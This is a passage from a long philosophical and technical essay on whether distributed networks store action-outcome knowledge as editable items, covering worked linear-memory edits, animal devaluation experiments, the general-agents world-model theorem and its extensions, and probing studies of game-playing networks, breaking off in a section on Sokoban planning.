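In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) claim to have a concrete counterexample to Ramsey and colleagues' argument. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network where one can add or delete a single representation. A defender of the original argument can answer that no feature of such a model is really both discrete and distributed.

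In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan says that people who treat beliefs as separate items might mean that the mind consists of separate parts, or only that something in the mind makes separate beliefs possible, as pieces of paper changing hands make payments possible. Bogdan thinks everyday talk about beliefs commits people to the weaker claim at most, and that no discovery about networks could refute that claim.

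These replies may be enough to defend the view that human beliefs exist, but they do not help an engineer much. She needs to know whether she can calculate a change to the weights that alters only the item about the red valve.

### A memory with four weights

The two-weight predictor described earlier showed that an engineer can change one item even when every item depends on every weight. A slightly larger example shows what determines the damage to other items. A matrix memory links keys to values. Here, a key is the pattern for an action in a situation, and a value is the pattern for its outcome. The red valve's key is k₁ = (1, 1) and the blue valve's is k₂ = (1, −1). Each outcome consists of two numbers, the rise in flow into the drain and the fall in flow through the pump, both in litres per second. The red valve's outcome is v₁ = (1, 2), and the blue valve's is v₂ = (3, 1). Four weights,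 in two rows, store both facts:

W = [[2, −1], [1.5, 0.5]]

To recall an outcome, the memory multiplies each entry in a row by the matching entry in the key, then adds the results. For the red valve, the first row gives 2×1 + (−1)×1 = 1 and the second gives 1.5×1 + 0.5×1 = 2, which are the correct values.

Now suppose that a refit connects the red valve to the drain alone, so that its outcome becomes (2, 0). The difference between the new outcome and the old one is (1, −2). The engineer multiplies each entry of this difference by each entry of k₁ and divides by k₁·k₁, which is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. This gives the change to the weights:

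ΔW = [[0.5, 0.5], [−1, −1]]

The new weights are [[2.5, −0.5], [0.5, −0.5]], so all four have changed. The table shows the effect on the memory's predictions, including its predictions for a green valve, whose key is (1, 0), and for the red valve seen from an unusual angle.

| Input | Key | Overlap with k₁ | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red valve | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
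| Red valve, unusual angle | (1, 0.8) | 0.9 | (1.2, 1.9) | (2.1, 0.1) |
| Green valve | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| Blue valve | (1, −1) | 0 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |

The prediction for the blue valve stays exactly the same, while the prediction for the green valve moves by half the intended change. For any key k, the rule is:

change in prediction = (new v₁ − old v₁) × (k₁·k) / (k₁·k₁)

The fraction is the overlap shown in the table, and the formula does not include the number of weights an item depends on. The edit harms the green valve's prediction, which uses only the two weights in the first column because the second entry of its key is 0, but not the blue valve's, which uses all four. In this memory, an edit has side effects because items overlap, and storing an item across many weights is not enough to cause them.

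The example also reveals an ambiguity in the phrase "separable part". W is the sum of two matrices, one for each valve:

W = [[0.5, 0.5], [1, 1]] + [[1.5, −1.5], [0.5, −0.5]]

The inference looks convincing only if "part" means a region of the network in the second premise but can also mean one term in a sum in the third. If a part has to be a region, the second premise is true of this memory, because no weight or group of weights belongs to the red valve alone. But then the third premise is false, because the engineer has just changed the item on its own. If a part can also be a term in a sum, the example doesn't refute the third premise, but the second is false. Similarly, every instant of a recording of a flute and a drum mixes the two, but anyone who has the flute's exact waveform can subtract it.

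Because the memory's answer is a sum, it also makes sense to ask which stored facts caused it, a question Ramsey and colleagues thought was meaningless. When the input is the red valve's key, the blue valve's matrix contributes (0, 0), so the fact about the blue valve makes no difference to the answer, even though its weights take part in the computation. When the input is the green valve's key, each fact contributes half of its outcome, and the halves add up to (2, 1.5). One could therefore say of this memory, as people say of Clouseau, that one stored fact was active on a given occasion and another was not.

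The example counts as distributed storage under the definition in Tim van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, which makes superposition, the storing of several contents in the same resources, the essence of distribution. A critic might still object that the division into two facts depends on the choice of keys. The same four weights are also the sum of a matrix for the key (1, 0) and a matrix for the key (0, 1), so W determines which facts it contains only together with the inputs that the memory actually receives. If the station has only a red and a blue valve, the memory receives only their two keys, and the division by valves is the one that explains its answers.

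Changing one fact also doesn't always require extensive retraining. If the engineer trains this memory only on the new fact about the red valve, one ordinary training step with a suitable step size produces exactly the ΔW above. Some methods for editing language models use a version of this calculation.

### When the keys are crowded

Someone who believes that editing is hard could still object that real networks rarely have keys with no overlap. In Network A, for example, the input codes for all three animals begin with 11, so every pair of statements overlaps. If a matrix memory used these codes, an edit to "dogs have legs" would carry three quarters of the change over to "cats have legs" and all of it over to "dogs have fleas", whose code switches on every unit that the code for "dogs have legs" does. Network A's hidden units could reduce or increase these overlaps, so the figures are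 only a guide. Because Network A's facts were both spread out and overlapping, we cannot tell from it which of the two would make them hard to edit.

Overlap also produces the automatic generalisation that Hinton counts as a benefit. Ramsey and colleagues report that Network A correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", though its training had included neither statement. Edits can generalise in the same way. In the table, the edit to the red valve carried over almost entirely to the view from an unusual angle, because the key for that view overlaps with k₁ by 0.9. An engineer wants the inputs that concern one item to overlap heavily with each other and very little with all others. If an item has a common cause in Davies's sense, the engineer may need to edit only one key or a tight cluster of keys.

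These two goals can conflict for action-outcome knowledge, because near neighbours such as "open the valve" and "close the valve" can have opposite outcomes. If their keys overlap by 0.95, the simple edit to one also applies 95 per cent of the change to the other.

An engineer who knows which items are at risk can choose an edit that protects some of them. To protect the green valve, she can use a different change, [[0, 1], [0, −2]]. The red valve's outcome still becomes (2, 0), and the green valve's prediction stays at (2, 1.5), but the blue valve's prediction moves from (3, 1) to (2, 3). She cannot protect both green and blue, because the red valve's key is twice the green valve's key minus the blue valve's. Any weights that keep the predictions for green and blue therefore also keep the old prediction for red. In general, a careful edit can avoid changing the predictions for items with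 overlapping keys, unless the key she wants to edit is a weighted sum of the keys she wants to protect.

A linear memory with n input units can have at most n linearly independent keys. If it stores more than n facts, some of them can't be changed without disturbing others. Other designs also have limits. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports that a Hopfield network with N units can hold only about 0.18N distinct memories.

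Edits interfere with each other less in larger networks, though. Suppose that each key is a random list of n entries, each either 1 or −1. The overlap between two such keys is typically about 1/√n. With 10,000 entries, one edit moves the prediction for an unrelated item by about 1 per cent of the intended change. These errors accumulate over many edits, and after 100 of a similar size, the typical disturbance is about 10 per cent. This suggests that a single edit does little damage but thousands of edits can do a lot. The calculation understates the interference between related actions, because their keys are not random.

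Trained networks are also harder to edit than the four-weight example for reasons that don't follow from distributed storage alone. The engineer knows the keys in the example, but she would have to discover them in a trained network. Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, raises a similar problem for the idea that the brain stores beliefs as sentences in a code. The physical features shared by copies of the same symbol might be so diffuse and complex that nobody could build a detector to read them. Dennett considers this a practical obstacle rather than a deep one, but it would still be enough to stop an engineer. Editing a deep network is harder still because it may store the same fact in several layers, and its units do more than add and multiply.

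### A brother in Cleveland

Dennett also describes a difficulty that would remain even if a scientist could read the code of the brain and rewire it as delicately as she liked. In his example, she tries to give Tom, an only child, the false belief that he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters, he says that he has an older brother in Cleveland. The friend then asks for the brother's name. Tom may be startled by what he has just said and take it back, or he may insist both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett thinks the scientist has not given Tom a belief in either case.

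He leaves open whether a belief could be wired in, but concludes that the scientist could add this one only by adding many others that fit with it, perhaps indefinitely many. In a footnote, he reports Joan Straumanis's suggestion that Tom's brain might grow these supporting beliefs itself around the inserted one, as an oyster grows a pearl. When he retells the story in Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box*, the patient makes up a name, Alfonso, and a job as a taxi driver, much as people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, invent answers to fill gaps.

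Dennett aimed the story at the theory that the brain keeps a library of sentences, so it doesn't support the view that distributed storage prevents editing. The surgeon can write a legible sentence in exactly the right place and still fail, because of what the belief means. Someone who has a brother has a relative with a name, an age and a history, however the brain stores the fact. Facts about actions have connections too, although often fewer, so a successful edit to the fact about the red valve must also change what follows from it.

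A dispositionalist would describe Tom's case in much the same way. On Schwitzgebel's account, Tom is ready to mention the brother but lacks nearly all the other dispositions that go with believing in him. A successful edit therefore has to change the whole pattern of answers, plans, inferences and expectations. That is a demanding standard, but it doesn't imply that the change will be hard to make, because dispositionalism doesn't specify what produces the pattern. A single switch could produce it, in which case an engineer could change everything at once. Similarly, salt is soluble throughout, with no separate part that makes it so, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to make the salt insoluble. Concluding that a belief must be hard to edit because it is only a disposition requires a further assumption about the mechanism.

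Even explicitly stored knowledge can be hard to edit. The pumping station may keep the line about the red valve in its main database, in a backup and in the memory of a maintenance robot. If an engineer corrects only one copy, the others remain, and the backup may later restore the old version. If she deletes "turning the red valve stops the pump" but leaves "turning the red valve closes the intake" and "the pump stops when the intake closes", a program that draws inferences will soon derive the deleted line again. A trained network might recover knowledge in a similar way.

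This problem can arise on the representationalists' view, which distinguishes core beliefs from derived ones. Egan wrote in 1995 that nobody had explained how the two are related. Without that explanation, an engineer who deletes the sentence that stores a core belief may not know which other beliefs will be lost too.

Dennett adds that no system can store everything as sentences. The mechanism that draws the inferences needs information about which sentences are relevant and what follows from them. If the system stores that information as more sentences, it needs another mechanism to use those, and so on without end. At least some of the information must therefore take another form, such as the way the mechanism works, and an engineer would not find it by searching the stored sentences.

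### Observations for and against the inference

A single failed edit would not show that distributed storage makes editing impossible, because the engineer may have used a poor method or the wrong key. The evidence would be stronger if several good methods failed in the same way. In a network as small as Network A, researchers could search very widely for changes to the weights, and the evidence would be much stronger if even the best change always damaged unrelated facts. The strongest evidence would be that even items with little overlap with anything else cannot be changed alone.

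The inference that distributed storage makes a single item hard to change would be weaker if engineers could change most of the weights in a layer and replace one fact in all its uses while leaving unrelated facts intact. It would be weaker still if the overlap between two items, measured before the edit, predicted how much an edit to one disturbed the other. Edits without side effects are not enough on their own, because an edit that changes only the answer to one question leaves nearly all of the old disposition in place.

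Researchers could also vary spread and overlap independently by training four networks on the same hundred facts about a pumping station. Two networks would store each fact in a few weights, and two would spread each fact over all their weights. Within each pair, one network would use keys that hardly overlap, and the other would use keys that overlap heavily. If spread makes editing hard, both spread-out networks should be hard to edit. If overlap is the cause, both networks with heavily overlapping keys should be hard to edit, and the spread-out network whose keys hardly overlap should be about as easy to edit as its local counterpart.

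## Must an agent that reaches many goals know what its actions lead to?

Psychologists encountered the pump controller's problem in rats decades ago. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it knows that pressing brings the food, or only because training gave it a habit of pressing whenever it sees the lever. Both kinds of rat press as long as they want the food. Their behavior should differ once the experimenter makes the food worthless, since only a rat that knows what the lever produces has a reason to stop.

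### Rats that stop pressing

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also fed them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the lever food and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a later test, when pressing the lever no longer produced food, the rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control group.

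Both groups had acquired an aversion, so a general wariness of food cannot explain the difference. No food came during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing the lever now brought something unpleasant. Training must have left them with a link between the lever and that particular food.

Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation, and they still use it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test they had 45 minutes to fill up on either that flavour or another one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned.

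An animal that keeps pressing the lever is harder to interpret. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, found that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had already eaten the pellets in that less hungry state. A rat may know that the lever brings pellets but not yet have learned that pellets are worth less to it when it is less hungry. By Chisholm's point about belief and desire, then, persistent pressing alone does not show that the rat doesn't know what pressing leads to.

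### Five rooms in a ring

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, has two families of methods that match the two kinds of rat. Both use the value of taking action a in situation s, written Q(s, a). This is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

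R(s) is the reward in the present situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to situation s′. The sum is over every situation s′ that could follow, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A model-based agent stores R and P and plans by working out Q when it has to choose. A model-free agent learns Q from experience and stores only the result. If the food turns bad, the model-based agent changes one entry in R, and its choices change accordingly. The model-free agent's values still reflect the food's old worth, so it keeps pressing until new experience corrects them. Model-free agents also have to relearn their policy when the environment's dynamics change, as *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) points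 out.

An agent with many goals could also store the best first move toward each one. Suppose five rooms stand in a ring, numbered clockwise, and the agent can move clockwise or anticlockwise. A table of where each move leads has 10 entries, two for each room. A table of best first moves has 20, one for each pairing of a starting room with a different goal room. If someone moves the agent's food from room 4 to room 1, an agent with the second table only has to look up the entries for room 1 instead. It adapts at once, even though its table doesn't record where any move leads.

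Suppose that the clockwise door from room 3 to room 4 jams, but the way back stays open. This changes one of the 10 entries in the table of transitions. It changes 3 of the 20 entries in the table of first moves, because the agent must now set off anticlockwise to get from room 3 to room 4, from 3 to 5, and from 2 to 4.

The gap widens in a larger ring. With 101 rooms, jamming one door changes 1 of the 202 transitions but 1,275 of the 10,100 first moves. The jammed door lies on the shortest route for one pair of rooms one step apart, two pairs two steps apart, and so on up to fifty pairs fifty steps apart, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 pairs. As the ring grows, the share of transitions that change approaches zero, while the share of first moves that change approaches one eighth.

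But a trained network doesn't have to be a lookup table. It might compute every first move from the rule "take the shorter way round unless it passes through the jammed door", with the door's position stored in a single weight. Changing that weight would correct all 1,275 moves at once. The number of answers that must change therefore doesn't determine how many weights must change.

### Changing where an action leads

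The jammed door suggests a second test, in which the experimenter changes a transition instead of a reward. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used both tests on people. They wanted to know whether people rely on a method between planning and stored values, called the successor representation. An agent that uses it stores, for each pair of situations i and j, the number of visits to j it can expect after starting in i, with later visits counting for less. If M(i, j) is that number, the value of starting in i is

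V(i) = Σ M(i, j) · R(j)

Changing the rewards R changes the values immediately. A jammed door makes M out of date, and the agent can correct M only through further experience or planning.

In the first experiment, 58 people played games in which they watched short sequences of pictures that ended in rewards, then said which starting picture they preferred. Next they saw only the later parts of the sequences, in which either the final rewards or the links between the second and third pictures had been swapped. Either swap made the other starting picture the better one. They then stated their preference again.

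A model-free agent would not change its preference after either swap, and a planner would change it equally after both. An agent with only a successor representation would respond to the swapped rewards but not to the swapped links. The participants responded to both, but more strongly to the rewards, and they took longer to answer after the links had changed. Momennejad and colleagues explain this as a mixture of stored long-run predictions and planning. They found the same difference in a second experiment, where people chose routes through the rooms of a castle.

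*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* says that researchers traditionally took success on either test as a sign of planning. The successor representation gives reason to doubt that success on the reward test shows planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains how an agent can make flexible choices that look like planning by applying model-free learning to stored predictions.

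A planner that learns new transitions more slowly than new rewards could also produce the pattern Momennejad and colleagues found. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) includes such a planner among its simulations. However, participants in the first experiment reached the learning criterion no faster for changed rewards than for changed links, which counts against this explanation.

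The ring shows how much an agent has to revise if it stores expected visits. Suppose the agent moves at random and stores an expected number of visits for every pair of rooms, including each room paired with itself.

| What the agent stores | Changes with 5 rooms | Changes with 101 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 1 of 10 | 1 of 202 |
| Best first moves | 3 of 20 | 1,275 of 10,100 |
| Expected visits | 20 of 25 | 10,100 of 10,201 |

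Nearly every count of expected visits depends on the door. But all the changes follow one formula:

change in M(i, j) = c × M(i, 3) × (M(3, j) − M(4, j))

The right-hand side uses the old counts, and c is the same for every entry. In the five-room ring, the counts of visits to room 1 do not change because room 1 is equally far from rooms 3 and 4. The correction has the same form as the edit to the four-weight memory described earlier, in which one list of numbers multiplies another. An engineer who knew the formula could exactly update the whole table for one jammed door, even though no single entry stores the fact about the door.

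### A theorem about agents with many goals

An agent can therefore reach many goals without a table of transitions, though it might still need the information in such a table. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that is good enough at reaching varied goals must have learned what its actions lead to, however its designers built or trained it.

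They define a world model as any approximation of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) whose error is limited. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent always sees the true state and that its policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always produce the same action.

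The goals are conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Designers can combine them into sequences, such as "reach room 3, then push the clockwise door, then be in room 4 at the next step", and can join alternatives with "or". A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence.

The theorem requires a level of competence, described by a failure rate δ. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any policy could achieve. If the best possible policy reaches a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must reach it at least 72 per cent of the time. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

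|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a door opens with probability 0.7, the estimate obtained from an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is off by at most about 0.07. The same bound holds for an agent with δ = 0.9, which may fall 90 per cent short of the best possible chance of success, if it maintains that level on goals of depth 901. Even a very unreliable agent must therefore have accurate information about its actions if it stays within this margin of the best policy on long enough tasks.

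The guarantee is weak for rare outcomes. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of causing a flood, the error bound for δ = 0.1 and n = 101 is about 0.0047, nearly five times that probability, so the agent could meet the theorem's standard while treating the flood as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with limited competence need not learn such transitions.

### How a bet reveals a probability

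The proof gives a method for extracting the probabilities. Suppose the door from room 3 to room 4 sticks, so that a push gets the agent through with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it in room 3. To find this number without looking inside the agent, an engineer starts it in room 1 and gives it a goal that involves pushing the door on ten separate visits to room 3. If the agent's first move is clockwise, it succeeds only if the door opens at most r times in the ten pushes; if its first move is anticlockwise, only if the door opens more than r times.

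The first move commits the agent to one side of a bet. With a 0.7 chance of getting through each time, the odds are:

| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Anticlockwise |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Anticlockwise |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Clockwise |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Clockwise |

The engineer raises r from 0 to 10 and watches for the switch. An optimal agent switches at r = 7, which it would do only if the probability were between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range.

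An imperfect agent may choose the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the better one's. At r = 7 the ratio is 0.38 to 0.62, or about 0.62, so any agent with δ below 0.38 must still choose correctly. An agent with δ = 0.5 could choose wrongly at both r = 6 and r = 7, but not at r = 5 or r = 8. A higher failure rate therefore makes the point where the agent switches bets less exact, but the agent must still switch.

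The theorem does not cover an agent that looks only one step ahead. If such an agent wants to be in room 4 at the next step and pushes the clockwise door, its choice shows only that this door is at least as likely to get it there as the anticlockwise one. The door could open nine times in ten or once in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an optimal agent of this kind put no useful limit on any transition probability. The theorem also does not cover the pump controller with its one habit, because that controller does not handle longer and more varied tasks.

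The agent also needs to know only what its actions lead to, not whether one effect causes another. Suppose turning the red valve stops the pump and puts out a warning light in the same step. An agent can choose optimally for every goal in that station without knowing whether the light goes out because the pump stops. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs such causal knowledge to adapt to changes in its environment, such as a broken light, but not to pursue new goals in an unchanged one.

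A test of the extraction method used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agent gained experience, it could achieve longer goals, and the extracted probabilities became more accurate. For some goals, the agent failed completely at every level of training, so it never met the theorem's standard. The average error in the extracted probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem's bound does, so good average performance was enough for the method to work, at least in this small environment.

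### Challenges to the assumptions

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes (2026) objects that the original theorem excludes both cases, and extends it to cover them in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. The extended theorem applies to agents that randomise only if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin before every bet would pick the better side half the time, so we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

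Cifuentes also uses much simpler goals. The engineer's bet with ten pushes covers 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures, divided between the two first moves. In the simpler version, each first move commits the agent to a single sequence. For example, an agent that starts clockwise succeeds only if the door opens on each of the next three pushes, and one that starts anticlockwise succeeds only if the door stays shut on the next push. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, three openings in a row have a probability of 0.34 and one failure has a probability of 0.30, so an optimal agent starts clockwise. If the engineer asks for four openings instead, their probability falls to 0.24 and the agent starts anticlockwise. These two choices place the door's probability of opening between 0.68 and 0.72. For deterministic agents, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster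 than in the original theorem.

Extending the theorem to agents with limited sight has a strange consequence, which Cifuentes discusses. Suppose all five rooms look identical. It must still be possible to infer from an optimal agent's choices how often the door opens. But after placing its bet, the agent does best by wandering at random, since it will eventually return to room 3 and push the door often enough. It may even reach its goal without being able to tell that it has. The result depends on defining goals by where the agent really is, not by what it sees, and on giving it unlimited time. If the goals concerned only what the agent sees, it would not need to know the underlying world, and Cifuentes expects that penalizing the agent for taking longer could make the theorem false.

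Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to requiring one failure rate to hold across all goals. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, a deterministic agent that is not optimal and chooses only by its current state and goal will do worse than that rate on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. An agent may also navigate well while being completely wrong about doors it never uses. A guarantee based on its worst performance would then be useless for judging what it knows about the doors it uses every day.

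They therefore certify one transition at a time, with goals whose best chance of success depends only on that transition. Their bets compare exactly r openings in n pushes with exactly r + 1. If p is the probability that the door opens, the second outcome is more likely when p is greater than (r + 1)/(n + 1). The switching point therefore places p between two neighbouring marks on a scale divided into n + 1 equal parts. With ten pushes and p = 0.7, the agent switches at r = 7, which places p between 7/11 and 8/11. For a certified transition and a failure rate below one half, the error is at most

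|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67 per cent at depth 100 in their experiment, compared with 5.31 per cent from the original theorem. The improvement depends on a low failure rate, because the second term does not shrink as n grows. For P = 0.7, δ = 0.2 and n = 100, their formula gives 0.078, slightly worse than the original's 0.073.

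Certification also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues use this figure to decide which transitions to certify, not to calculate the agent's own estimate. The method is therefore better suited to checking where an agent's information is accurate, when a simulator is available, than to finding out what an agent knows about a world that nobody has measured. Lu and colleagues also prove that where an agent performs badly, someone can construct a false model of the world in which the same choices look competent, so its behaviour there could come from wrong information or from poor planning.

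In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This result supports using the method to identify where an agent is reliable. It is weaker evidence on whether ordinary trained networks contain world models, because these agents were built to plan with an explicit table of estimated transitions.

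### Different stores behind the same choices

Richens and colleagues show that the transition probabilities can be inferred from an agent's choices, so the policy contains that information. This is the sense of "contain" in their paper's title. They say that the result does not establish that the agent uses a world model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what it knows. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that "world model" has no settled meaning and that people can view even a policy as implicitly containing one.

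The claim still has more substance than some earlier ones. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem that supposedly showed that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is also true of a controller that does the same thing in every situation. Under their own theorem, an agent that reaches many goals must make choices from which an observer can calculate what each action does.

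As with Budding's Eiffel Tower networks, two agents can make the same choices and store very different things. One might store the number 0.7 for the sticking door and calculate its answer to every bet from that. Another might store its answers to the eleven bets, one for each value of r. Suppose the door starts to open only 2 times in 10. The first agent needs one new number, while the second needs five new answers, for r from 2 to 6, and revised answers for every other goal that the door affects. Before the change, no test of their choices could tell the two agents apart, so the theorem cannot show whether a network stores the fact about the door as a separate item, where it stores it, or whether an engineer could change it without changing anything else.

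The second agent is implausible if its competence is broad, because there are so many possible goals. In the ring of five rooms there are 10 combinations of room and action, which give 1,024 possible sets. Each set can be a condition to meet now, at the next step or eventually, which makes 3,072 basic goals and over 9 million sequences of two. The number of ways to join those sequences with "or" is 2 raised to a power of over 9 million. Many of these goals are equivalent, but no network could store a separate answer for each of the rest. An agent that did well on all of them would have to produce many answers from shared machinery, which is close to what Davies means by a common cause.

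This argument depends on how many goals the agent handles. The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only n goals for each transition, and Cifuentes uses simpler ones. An agent competent at only those goals could store each answer separately and still satisfy the theorem. Weaker assumptions make the theorem apply to more agents but give less reason to expect a compact store inside them. Machinery shared across goals could also take several forms, including a planner, a rule for first moves or a table of expected visits.

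The theorem implies that if an engineer deletes the information about the door so thoroughly that no bet can reveal it, the agent must fall below the required standard on at least one of the bets about that door. But the proof doesn't imply that the agent must then fail with other doors. A single agent can have accurate information about some transitions and poor information about others, as Lu and colleagues' agents did, although uneven experience caused the difference in their case, not an edit.

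The bets could also be used to check an edit. If an engineer changes what a network stores about the door from 0.7 to 0.2, its switching point in the bets with ten pushes should move from 7 to 2. If the network outputs 0.2 when queried but still switches at 7, the edit has not changed the knowledge that guides its actions.

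## Have predictions of action outcomes been found inside trained networks?

Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a capable agent's policy contains information about outcomes, but it does not show what form that information takes. To find out, researchers look inside trained networks for states that represent an action's outcome. They have found such states, mostly in networks that play games, and have changed the networks' behavior by changing those states.

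A state like this can be explicit for a moment even if the knowledge behind it is not stored explicitly. When someone asks about the red valve, the computer that simulates the station's pipes might write "pump stops" into its working memory, and another program might read this before it acts. The entry explicitly represents the outcome, but it disappears after use. Similarly, a prediction in a network's activations shows that the network can work out what an action leads to, but not how the weights store the knowledge it uses.

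### Reading an activation, then changing it

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a stated property off a network's activations. To look for a prediction that the pump will stop, they record the activations on many occasions, label each record with what the pump did next, and train the probe to guess the label. A linear probe has one list of numbers wₖ for each possible answer k. If g is the list of activations, the probe picks the answer with the highest score:

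score for k = wₖ · g

An accurate probe proves little on its own. If the activations still contain most of the camera image, a large probe may learn to predict the pump's behaviour from the image itself. The network may also carry the information without using it. Researchers therefore add a second step, in which they push the activations towards a chosen answer while the network is running:

new g = g + wₖ

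If the network uses what the probe reads, its behaviour should change to fit the new answer. For example, if a controller is about to turn the red valve to stop the pump, adding the list for "the pump will keep running" should make it try something else.

This second step can fail even when the probe is perfectly accurate. Suppose two units always carry the same number, 1 if the pump will stop and −1 if it won't, but later layers use only the first unit. Probes with the lists (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) would all be right every time. Adding these lists to the units would change the first unit by 1, ½ and 0 respectively, so adding the third would have no effect on later layers. A vector can also change behaviour by disrupting the network, so a fair test compares its effect with that of random vectors of a similar size.

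A probe is easier to interpret when researchers know exactly what produced the network's training data. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) therefore studied language models trained on text about navigating an artificial grid world. They concluded that language models can learn the hidden concepts behind such text.

### From Othello to Sokoban

In an early test in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello without showing it a board or the rules. A probe could read the position of the discs from the network's activations, and when the researchers altered those activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that a linear probe worked well if it classified discs as belonging to the player to move or to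 the opponent, instead of as black or white.

The Othello network's internal representation of the board reflects moves already made, so it shows that the network tracks outcomes but not that it predicts them. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported evidence that a chess network represents moves it may make later and that these representations affect which move it chooses now.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for whole plans in a network trained by a model-free method to play Sokoban. In this puzzle, an agent pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

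The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of an 8-by-8 board. Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The possible outputs of each probe were up, down, left, right and never. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Both probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the activations. Adding the activations for the neighbouring squares hardly improved the results, which suggests that the network stores its prediction about a square at that square's own position.

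To test whether the network uses these predictions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the percentage of successes over 200 levels of each type.

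| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, and some worked much better than others. In the first layer, the probe's vectors for the box's route did only modestly better than the random ones. The third-layer results are much harder to explain by disruption alone.

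The network also seems to revise its plans. In some levels, the probes first showed an obvious route and then, once that route proved impossible, a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plans they read from the network became more accurate during the wait. During training, plans became readable at about the same time as the network began to solve more levels when given extra time.

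But these states might be intentions and not predictions. The label "the agent will push a box right off this square" describes what the agent later did, so it would fit a state that commands the push as well as one that predicts where the box will go. If the state is a command, strengthening it and seeing the agent make the push doesn't show that the network has information about what the push leads to. Better evidence is that when the probes show a push to the right from one square, they usually show the next push starting from the square where the box would land. To produce such a chain, the network needs information about where each push leaves the box.

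### Weights that move a box one square

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found a plan inside a network of the same design, and this plan predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network extra time to compute.

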